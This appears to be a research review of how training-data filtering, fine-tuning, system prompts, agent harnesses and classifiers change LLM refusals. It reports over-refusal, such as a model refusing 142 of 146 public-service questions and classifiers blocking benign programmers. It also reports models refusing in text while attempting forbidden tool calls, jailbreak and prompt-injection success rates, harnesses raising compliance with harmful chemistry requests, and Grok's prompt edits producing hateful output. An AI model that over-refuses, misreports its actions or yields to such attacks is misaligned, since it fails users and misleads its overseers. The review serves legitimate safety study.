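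Filtering facts out of a model's training data doesn't protect against a user who supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models then performed well, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two defences protect against different attacks. Neither defence worked, alone or combined, against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

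This matters less when the passage is easy to find, because the person could read it themselves. The model would still help if it could explain a technical paper to a novice or combine several papers. For closed models, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only for trusted users.

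Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. A model can learn to write abuse from almost any large collection of text. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful writing, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

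Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material from training data could leave models "naive" and unable to tell when someone was using them maliciously. Rathi and Radford tested a similar concern by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

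A model can learn to decline questions about a subject it hardly knows. Rathi and Radford think it does this by separating familiar from unfamiliar material. Their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that a developer couldn't easily have such a model discuss one forbidden topic and refuse another.

### Losing refusal by accident

Many people change a model's weights for reasons unrelated to its refusals. A company might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own documents to improve its answers to customers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, though the drop was smaller than after training on harmful examples. A modified fine-tuning method, designed to protect the internal structure behind refusal, preserved much more of the models' safety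 and kept their maths scores competitive.

The damage seems to follow the same pattern as deliberate removal. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusal in models that take sound as input, though the models could still detect harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that, in text models that gave almost no unsafe answers before fine-tuning, harmless training disrupts the link between a harmful request and the refusal. This would also explain why refusal can sometimes be recovered afterwards.

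A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can add safety examples to the customer's data, or repair the model before handing it over. Whoever fine-tunes a downloaded model has to do that work themselves. The company in the example would see its customer answers improve and could easily miss the change in refusals, because its tests would contain no requests that the model should refuse.

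## How much does the system prompt change?

In 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, relied heavily on the system prompt to make its models refuse harmful requests. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), putting the refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced how often the model answered such requests. With the policy, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand requests for help with serious crimes. xAI gives no figure for the model without the policy, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

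xAI also claims that the policy made refusals more precise, because the model reasoned about it and declined only requests that showed clear intent to do harm. That would mean the prompt improved the model's judgement. But a prompt can also increase refusals of harmful requests by making the model refuse more of everything. xAI published no refusal rates for harmless requests, which anyone would need to tell these explanations apart.

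### Judging better or refusing more

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as eyewitness identification, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose a model gives every request a score for how harmful it looks, and refuses anything above a cutoff. Harmful requests mostly score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap.

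Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of the two groups. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. The model refuses readily when c is negative, because the cutoff is low, and more reluctantly when c is positive.

Nobody can observe these scores directly, but two refusal rates are enough to estimate both measures. If H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F is the rate on harmless ones, then:

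*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))*

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The formulas assume both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Since z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84, d′ is about 2.12 and c is −0.22. The deployer then edits the system prompt, and the rates fall to 80% and 10%. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is still about 2.12, but c has risen to +0.22. The model has become more permissive, but it tells harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. If the new prompt had instead kept refusals of harmful requests at 90% and cut refusals of harmless ones to 10%, d′ would have risen to 2.56, and the model would have become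 better at telling the two apart.

### Thirteen models and 72 prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. They sent each model the same requests under 72 system prompts and once with no system prompt. The system prompts came from eight families, each with its own priority.

| Prompt family | What the prompts ask for |
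|---|---|
| Answer | Direct help with safe requests |
| Refuse | Declining harmful requests |
| Clarify | A question to the user when intent is unclear |
| Evidence | Answers only where the available information supports them |
| Hierarchy | Priority for system instructions over the user's |
| Source isolation | Treating quoted or retrieved text as information, not as instructions |
| Safe help | A safe alternative when full help would be harmful |
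| Transform | Summarising or classifying harmful text without following it |

Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague Refuse prompt was one short sentence about putting safety first. An explicit one described the kinds of request to decline, and the most detailed ones also covered what to do in doubtful cases.

To measure refusals, Gupta and Tanwisuth sent ten open-weight models 850 requests, 600 of them harmful. To save money, they sent GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were harmful, so the results for these three models are much less certain.

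The researchers then estimated how much each factor mattered. Each figure below is the variation a factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the analysis leaves unexplained. The figures range from 0 to 1 but don't add up to 1.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability | Effect on criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it was | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Prompt family | 0.08 | 0.29 |
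| Prompt clarity | 0.01 (not statistically significant) | 0.19 |

The choice of model strongly predicted both how readily a model refused and how well its refusals separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The prompt clearly affected how readily a model refused, but had little effect on how well it separated the two kinds of request. This pattern held when the researchers used only the ten open-weight models, and when they used only the 28 shared requests.

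All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts (average c of 0.30) than under Answer prompts (average c of 0.55). For a model with the study's average d′ of about 2.37, switching from an Answer prompt to a Refuse prompt would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless requests from about 4% to 7%.

The differences between models were larger. Gemma 4 31B had a d′ of 3.02 and Llama 3.1 8B had 1.79. If both had the study's average criterion, Gemma would refuse about 86% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while Llama would refuse about 68% and 9%. A prompt that only moved Llama's criterion would raise or lower both rates together, so it could not improve both.

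Prompt families had some effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 under Answer prompts, 2.28 under Clarify prompts and 2.25 under Evidence prompts. But these differences may have little to do with how well models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The measures count only outright refusals, so a model that responds to a harmful request with a question or a safe alternative gets the same score as one that complies. Under Clarify prompts, the share of replies that asked for more information rose from 32% to 47%. Whenever such a question replaced the refusal of a harmful request, d′ fell, even if the model had detected the harm.

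More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily. The average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with the most detailed, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. A deployer who writes longer safety rules to reduce both kinds of error may mostly be exchanging one for the other.

### What the 13-model study leaves open

The labels are a weak point. Llama 3.1 8B classified the replies without seeing the requests, and a human rater who checked 105 replies from the three frontier models agreed with the final labels on only 69%. The rater agreed on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 safe alternatives, so the findings on refusals are more reliable than those on other kinds of reply.

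The study is also a poor test of xAI's claim that a model judges better when it can reason about a written policy. Gupta and Tanwisuth switched off reasoning in their newest Qwen model and set it to low in the three frontier models. Two DeepSeek models that reason before they answer had the lowest d′, at 0.98 and 1.18. But the researchers capped open-weight models' replies at 512 tokens, which may have cut off some DeepSeek replies before they reached an answer.

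Reasoning may make a prompt more effective, though the evidence for this concerns honesty, not refusal. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives dishonesty rates on a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut the rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning on, but only from 63% to 54% with reasoning off.

All 72 prompts also had responsible aims. Even the explicit Answer prompts called for direct help only with safe requests. The study therefore shows how much behaviour varies among prompts a careful deployer might write. A prompt written to encourage misuse could have a much larger effect.

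### Can a prompt replace safety training?

A student on a Harvard course in AI alignment and safety tested whether a good prompt could replace safety training. The student compared DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with little safety training, with RealSafe-R1-8B, a related model that had received extra safety training. The system prompts were a few sentences about being helpful and harmless, a list of eight principles, thirty lines of rules, and every combination of these. The student also ran each model with no system prompt.

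Every prompt greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals of toxic requests. With suitable prompts, its refusal rate on those requests came within 5% of that of RealSafe, the safety-trained model. It also refused about half as many of the most difficult harmless requests as RealSafe did, and between a fifth and a tenth as many of the ordinary borderline ones. By the measures above, the DeepSeek model with a good prompt was better than RealSafe at telling toxic requests from harmless ones.

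That doesn't show that the prompt improved the DeepSeek model's discriminability, because the two models have different weights, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama. RealSafe was also easy to beat on over-refusal, since it refused 98% to 100% of the difficult harmless requests. A better safety-trained model might have done as well as the prompted one.

The experiment was small, with 400 requests for the refusal tests and three runs per condition. The over-refusal results varied so much that the student ran no significance tests. The student also didn't try jailbreaks, so the results apply only to people who ask openly for something harmful. It's reasonable to conclude that a prompt can make a model with little safety training refuse many harmful requests, but not that a prompt can replace the training.

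The student also tried the prompts on three older commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a system prompt made these models refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, much like the change in criterion that Gupta and Tanwisuth found. But the two studies got different results for short prompts. The shortest prompt caused the most over-refusal in the DeepSeek model, whereas in the larger study models refused least readily when given vague prompts.

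### When Grok's instructions changed

Two incidents in 2025 involved changes to the instructions of a chatbot already in public use. Early on 14 May, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

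Whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot at all hours. It didn't mention the underlying model in its statement. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

The second incident began late on 7 July, when an update brought old instructions back into use. Over the next day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. To find the cause, xAI then experimented with the instructions, including removing parts of them. It blamed three passages, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes in full. They instructed Grok to be blunt and unafraid of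 offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

According to xAI, these passages led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have responded responsibly or refused. None of the passages mentions refusal, so a deployer who was only trying to make a bot livelier could weaken a guardrail in the same way.

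xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as NDTV reported, and repeated this in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave a different impression. News From The States quotes him as saying that his team had spent several hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

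Both accounts could be true. xAI's experiments suggest that the same weights behaved differently depending on whether the three passages were present. They don't show that another company's model would have praised Hitler under the same instructions. Those instructions contain nothing about Nazis, so that material had to come from the weights or from the posts Grok was reading. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said the toxic posts didn't surprise him because developers initially train such models on unfiltered internet text.

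Another instruction may have contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to say that it should not avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that line on 8 July, the day it suspended Grok's replies. Outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from this line and how much from the old instructions.

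xAI continued to fix problems by editing the prompt. Willison (2025) recorded a change meant to stop Grok from giving its surname as Hitler, which instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction. Such a fix takes minutes, but its first wording may not cover every way in which users raise the subject.

### Why a prompt is a weak place for a guardrail

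A refusal policy in a system prompt protects only the products that include it. Someone who calls the model directly can usually use a different prompt or none at all. According to CyberScoop, the security company SplxAI tested Grok 4 without a system prompt and found that it was very easy to jailbreak and gave detailed harmful answers. Better prompting made a large difference. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, but they are consistent with xAI's own account of how much Grok 4 depended on its prompt.

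A company that hosts a model can partly solve this by locking part of the system prompt. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI puts a fixed safety prompt at the start of every conversation and adds the customer's own system message after it. The customer can add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, but can't delete xAI's text. When xAI placed jailbreaks in the customer's part of the prompt, the model still answered no more than 1% of harmful requests. This protection exists only on servers xAI controls. If a model's weights are public, anyone who runs a copy can write the whole prompt.

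By April 2026 xAI had trained refusal into the weights as well. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. In ordinary chat tests, the model refused almost every harmful request, even when the system prompt contained a jailbreak.

A model that follows its system prompt closely is easier for a responsible deployer to restrict, but xAI reports that Grok 4.20's improvement at this also made it more vulnerable to prompts that encourage misuse. In automated tests where the model acted through tools, it cooperated with misuse in 18% of cases, and in 32% when the testers overrode the system prompt. The same override made no difference to Grok 4, which cooperated in 16% of cases either way.

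A user who can't edit the system prompt may still be able to override it. Developers train models to prioritise system instructions over the user's, and the user's over text from web pages or files. The model learns a tendency to follow this order, but no separate mechanism enforces it. IHEval, a benchmark from 2025, tests models on instructions from different levels of this order, including some that conflict. Gupta and Tanwisuth cite it as evidence that models often fail to follow the order.

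Their own results don't measure how often this happens. With hierarchy prompts, the share of replies that openly put higher-priority instructions first rose from 1.3% to 9.1%, but a model can follow the right instruction without mentioning priority, or mention priority and then follow the wrong one.

xAI's tests give a mixed picture. When users added known jailbreaks to harmful requests, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast answered no more than 1% of them, so the policy in the prompt nearly always prevailed. These were jailbreaks that xAI had chosen, and a determined user could try others. On AgentDojo, a test in which attackers try to divert a model from the task in its system prompt, often through text that its tools return, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. Grok 4's result included a system prompt with added safeguards, and xAI doesn't say whether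 Grok 4.20 had the same protection, so the difference may not come from the weights alone.

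## How much does the harness change?

Even a harness with no safety rules can change what a model refuses. Most harnesses add their own instructions, often to use tools and finish the job. Some split a task into steps, so the model may see a request to look up a compound but not the purpose that would have led it to refuse. Search results and program output can accumulate until the user's request is a small part of what the model reads. A harness can also let a model act on a question, not just answer it. If someone asks how to see a neighbour's medical records, a model in a clinic's harness may be able to fetch them.

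Refusals could also shift after a routine harness update. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tracked the quality of coding agents across 35 harness releases while keeping the model fixed. It notes that developers change harness code much more often than they retrain models.

### The same requests in chat and with tools

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful tasks, both as chatbots and as agents. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each task with the software functions an agent would need to carry it out.

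The researchers moved from chat to action in three steps. First, they added a system prompt that encouraged tool use, without providing any tools. Then they showed the model the functions but told it to answer in words. Finally, they told it to act.

| Model | Refusal rate in chat | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to act with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
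| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

On average, the models refused 92% of the tasks in chat and 53% as agents. The agent-style prompt had little effect by itself. Refusals fell in every model once the functions were visible, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in words. A model's refusal rate in chat was also a poor predictor of its rate as an agent. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but as agents one refused 10% of tasks and the other 78%.

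When the models had tools, their activations still separated harmful tasks from harmless ones. But at similar strengths of this harm signal, models that refused in chat often acted when they had tools, especially on the tasks that looked least harmful. This looks more like a higher threshold for refusing than a weaker ability to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones.

Part of the gap may come from how Rodríguez and colleagues measured it. A separate model judged the chat replies, while a program checked whether the agents had called the relevant functions. The chat and agent requests also differed slightly in wording. The researchers switched off reasoning where they could, so agents that reason before acting may behave differently.

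Other comparisons had similar results. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined only requests that five open-weight models had refused in chat. When the models had tools, between 10% and 52% of those requests led to an unsafe call, such as retrieving protected data without approval. The tool versions of the requests named the tools to use, which may have encouraged the calls. The researchers also restored the refusal direction in the models' activations to its level in chat. In most models this prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls, usually by making the model stop using tools rather than make a safer call.

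A model can refuse a request in its text while also attempting the forbidden tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open-weight models, mostly with jailbreaks, in settings such as finance and education. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 7%. Some of these calls may have been exploratory, made before the model decided to refuse, but a tester who read only the final messages would have missed them all.

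### Five scientific agents

The harnesses in these experiments were minimal. Lee, Sriram and Erichson tested five harnesses that other researchers had built for chemistry, biology and drug discovery (*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, 2026). They sent each harness 50 requests to make a chemical compound more harmful, and sent the same requests to the models without a harness. They measured compliance rather than refusal, as the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in three attempts.

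Without a harness, GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct requests. It complied with 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent, but its rate didn't rise in STELLA. DrugAgent also raised compliance by 46 percentage points in GPT-5.5 and 18 in GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the five harnesses raised compliance with direct requests in GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the study.

Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the increases. They used GPT-5.5 to judge the answers, and no chemist checked whether the advice would work. A harness that makes a model better at chemistry could also turn a vague harmful answer into one detailed enough for the judge to count, even if the model is no more willing to help.

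Benchmark results differ on whether the harness or the model matters more. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one harness as in another. The safest model was GLM-5.2 in one harness and MiniMax M3 in two others. In *ActBench* (2026), changing the model made more difference than changing the harness. With the model held constant, every harness failed in at least 73.7% of malicious runs.

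*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, may partly explain the disagreement. The weaker models it tested often caused harm whichever harness they ran in, while the results for stronger models depended more on the harness. A bad harness can't reduce refusals much in a model that seldom refuses anyway. All three benchmarks count successful attacks or harmful outcomes, so they measure refusal only indirectly.

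### Agents on public forums

In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) studied a much milder kind of refusal, in which a model stays silent when challenged. They used about 71,000 posts from Reddit and Moltbook, a discussion site organised by topic, each with a reply that challenged the post. The model played the original poster and could either answer the challenge or stay silent. The study shows how stable a model's behaviour is when its configuration changes, but because refusing only meant staying silent, it doesn't show whether the model would withhold dangerous help.

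The researchers examined four choices. They studied open and closed weights by comparing challenges the model could read with challenges it had information about but couldn't read.

| Choice | Effect on how often models declined |
|---|---|
| Model version | 25 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on a forum about building PCs, but about 0 on Moltbook; 28 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 |
| Open or closed weights | Closed models declined 4 to 31 points more often when they could read the challenge; open models declined 0 to 42 points less often |
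| Provider | From 0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 51.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, with no policy in the prompt |
| System prompt | 0% when the prompt required a reply; 93.5% to 100% when it told the model to decline |

The researchers changed these choices one at a time, so the figures don't show how their effects combine. The open models had 7 to 20 billion weights and the closed ones were probably far larger, so size could explain the difference between them. The provider comparison is also confounded, because Claude ran inside an agent and Llama didn't.

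The study tested the harness most directly by running Claude Opus 4.7 on its own and inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On the PC-building forum, the harness made almost no difference. The model declined 8% of challenges on its own and 7% inside Claude Code. Whether the model could read the challenge made a larger difference.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Declined when it could read the challenge | Declined when it couldn't |
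|---|---|---|
| On its own | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Inside Claude Code | 51.3% | 20.0% |

The harness widened the gap between the two conditions from 5 points to 31 by making the model decline more often in one and less often in the other. The average of the two fell only from 38% to 36%, so a tester who reported only that average would have missed the effect.

Zhang and colleagues attribute about 2.5 points of the 25-point difference between the two Claude versions to the model itself, 10 to Claude Code's default system prompt and 12.5 to the rest of its harness. These estimates come from 40 cases per condition, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. They are also hard to reconcile with the finding that Opus 4.7 declined equally often with and without the harness on the same forum, so they don't establish how much the harness contributed.

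### One harness on ten models

*The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for public agencies, where a confident answer with no legal basis can do real damage. The harness is designed to make refusals more accurate. Its policy gate adds rules to the system prompt based on the subject and risk of each question. A registry of 951 approved government sources limits which documents the model receives. The model must then complete a fixed form, which records its sources, whether it is refusing, and whether a person should review the answer.

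The researchers tested ten models on 146 questions about public services in South Australia, covering subjects such as court procedure, adult safeguarding and bushfires. The models should have refused 16 of the questions. Refusal-F1 combines precision, the share of a model's refusals that were correct, with recall, the share of the 16 questions that it refused.

*refusal-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

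When given only the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 142 of the 146, including all 16 it should have refused. Its recall was 100%, but its precision was only 11% and its refusal-F1 was 0.20. In the harness, it refused 24 questions, again including all 16, and its refusal-F1 rose to 0.80.

Refusal-F1 rose for all ten models, by 0.02 to 0.65. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, scored highest at 0.867, and Opus 4.7 scored highest among the large models. The published rates imply that GPT-4.1-mini correctly refused 13 of the 16 questions that called for refusal and wrongly refused one other, while Opus correctly refused all 16 but wrongly refused eight others. An agency most worried about unsafe answers might reasonably prefer Opus. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores also overlap heavily.

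Over-refusal fell sharply in the models that over-refused most. On 56 low-risk questions, Opus's refusal rate fell from 92.86% to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 54% to 9%.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the architecture around a model, not of a vendor's weights. The rise in refusal-F1 is weak evidence for this because the policy gate had access to the answer key. When a question was marked for refusal, the gate added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and record the refusal on the form. The researchers disclose this and regard the added text as help with formatting. They repeated parts of the analysis on the 103 questions that triggered no such cue, but these included none of the 16 questions marked for refusal, so they couldn't calculate refusal-F1. In real use, a classifier would have to supply the cue and would sometimes be wrong.

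The fall in over-refusal is more convincing, since low-risk questions came with no cue to refuse, but much of it may be due to the documents. The ten models refused 456 times when given only the questions, 218 times when also given documents from an ordinary search, and 238 times in the full harness. A model with no sources has some reason to decline a question about local court procedure. The harness also included an instruction to prefer a limited answer to a refusal.

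The harness got every model to complete the same form, but the quality of what they wrote still depended heavily on the weights. Refusal-F1 inside the harness ranged from 0.25 to 0.87 across models. Llama 3.1 8B cited a source in 87% of its replies, more than any other model, but the harness's checker found support for an average of only 7% of the citations in each reply, compared with 59% for Opus.

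### Refusals that software can check

A harness can refuse when software can verify the reason for refusing, such as a missing approval or the lack of an approved source. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a layer that compares each tool call with written rules, blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from the results. With a neutral system prompt, the layer reduced how often a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points in all six models. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the layer, although the test could have missed a drop of less than about 10 percentage points.

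Instructions in the harness can reduce how often models attempt forbidden calls. When the system prompt told models to check authorisation before each call, the share of interactions without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these gains may come from using tools less. Claude's high starting figure certainly did, because it made no tool calls in 74% of interactions under the neutral prompt. An agent that rarely uses tools will look safe on this measure but may not be very useful.

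Written rules also produce errors. They flagged 3.8% of legitimate interactions overall and 14.2% of those involving DeepSeek V3.2. A rule that checks one call at a time can also miss harm caused by several permitted calls together.

Software can check much less when the harm depends on what a person intends to do with an answer. A registry of approved sources can't tell a maintainer from an intruder, and if the harmful output is a paragraph of chemistry, there may be no forbidden tool call to block. To refuse such requests, a harness needs either the model's own judgement or a classifier. When researchers gave the model tools and told it to act, that judgement weakened the most.

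## What do classifiers add when the weights stay the same?

Companies use classifiers to judge requests that a harness's written rules can't sort. Anthropic's June 2026 release is a good test of what classifiers add, because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with new classifiers, and gave approved organisations Mythos 5 with some of those classifiers switched off.

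### What the classifiers cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists four subjects that trigger Fable 5's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), and work on building frontier language models. At launch, the Claude apps sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

The biology classifier was especially broad. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. For earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than models built specifically for protein tasks at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell.

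Anthropic can switch each classifier on or off separately without changing the model's weights. Approved cyber defenders got the model without the cyber classifiers. Its planned programme for biologists would instead remove the biology and chemistry classifiers and keep the cyber ones.

Anthropic first planned silent limits for requests about building frontier models. In the description that Willison (2026) quotes, the company proposed to change the prompt, steer the model's activations or add a small set of trained weights, and expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The last two methods act inside the model, so Fable 5 would no longer have been simply Mythos 5 with filters around it. The visible fallback that replaced this plan leaves the model unchanged.

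### Reading text and reading activations

Fable 5's cyber safeguard has two stages. First, a probe checks the model's activations on all traffic. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned value, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total passes a cutoff. The probe sends flagged conversations to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block.

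Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges. It then added versions of these that imitated jailbreaks, along with attacks from its own automated testers. It focused mainly on long tasks in which a model acts through tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

A probe takes very little extra compute because it uses activations the model already computes to write its reply, whereas a text classifier has to process the conversation again. A probe may also be harder to fool with strange wording. An attacker can disguise a request from a separate classifier, but the main model still has to interpret the request correctly to help with it, and its activations may reflect that interpretation.

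A company can place a text classifier in front of any model, but a probe only works with the weights it was trained on, because the same position in another model's activations means something different. Anthropic wanted the public to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, so it put them on Opus 4.8. It could reuse the text classifier unchanged but had to train a new probe on the same data. A company that rents a closed model through an API usually can't see the activations, so it can only add classifiers that read text.

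Anthropic had described this two-stage design in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2026. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what to block and allow, which the company uses to produce training examples. The first version of the system used only text classifiers, which added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. With a probe doing the first check, the extra computing fell to about 1%, and the system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

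### What the classifiers hold back

To evaluate the cyber classifiers, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of hacking tests in a mode that blocked requests without passing them to Opus 4.8. The model made no progress on any of the tests. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the result shows that the classifiers recognise undisguised cyber work, but it is weak evidence of how well they would stop a determined attacker.

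In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The system card reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the model had usually been working for some time before it was blocked.

When fallback is on, the user gets Opus 4.8's abilities, so Anthropic's tests of the two models without safeguards give a rough idea of how much ability the user loses in the switch.

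| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits built from Firefox flaws | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, average steps towards an exploit (out of 16) | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Unknown flaws found in open-source software (any crash) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

When the system switches to Opus 4.8, users lose a great deal of help with building exploits but very little with reproducing known flaws.

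The classifiers made no measurable difference on a broader test of harmful requests, which covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. Mythos 5, without the safeguards, gave a harmless response to 97.09% of the requests, and Fable 5, with its classifiers and fallback active, did so for 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of these requests presumably fell outside the four subjects that the new classifiers cover.

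The system prompt had more effect on that test. With the prompt from the Claude apps, Fable 5's harmless responses rose to 98.51%, so harmful ones fell by about half. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.01% to 0.49%. For harms such as illegal drug use, then, Fable 5's safety depends mostly on the model's training and its system prompt.

### The safety margin

Anthropic explains that it builds a safety margin into its classifiers, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A programmer who asks for help with an odd memory error might be blocked because the question resembles the early stages of an attack.

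The margin makes it less likely that a harmful request will get through by mistake. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier will often reach only the requests in the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category. It distinguishes them from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

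A wider margin changes the threshold at which a classifier flags a request, but doesn't improve its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic accepted the extra false alarms so that it could release the model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

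The launch announcement reports that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. This can't be compared directly with the January system's 0.05%, which is a share of requests. If each request had a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of sessions with 100 requests would include at least one. Most sessions are probably much shorter, which would make Fable 5's rate per request higher. The January system also covered a much narrower range of subjects. The 5% figure is an average over all users, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers interrupted biologists and security engineers.

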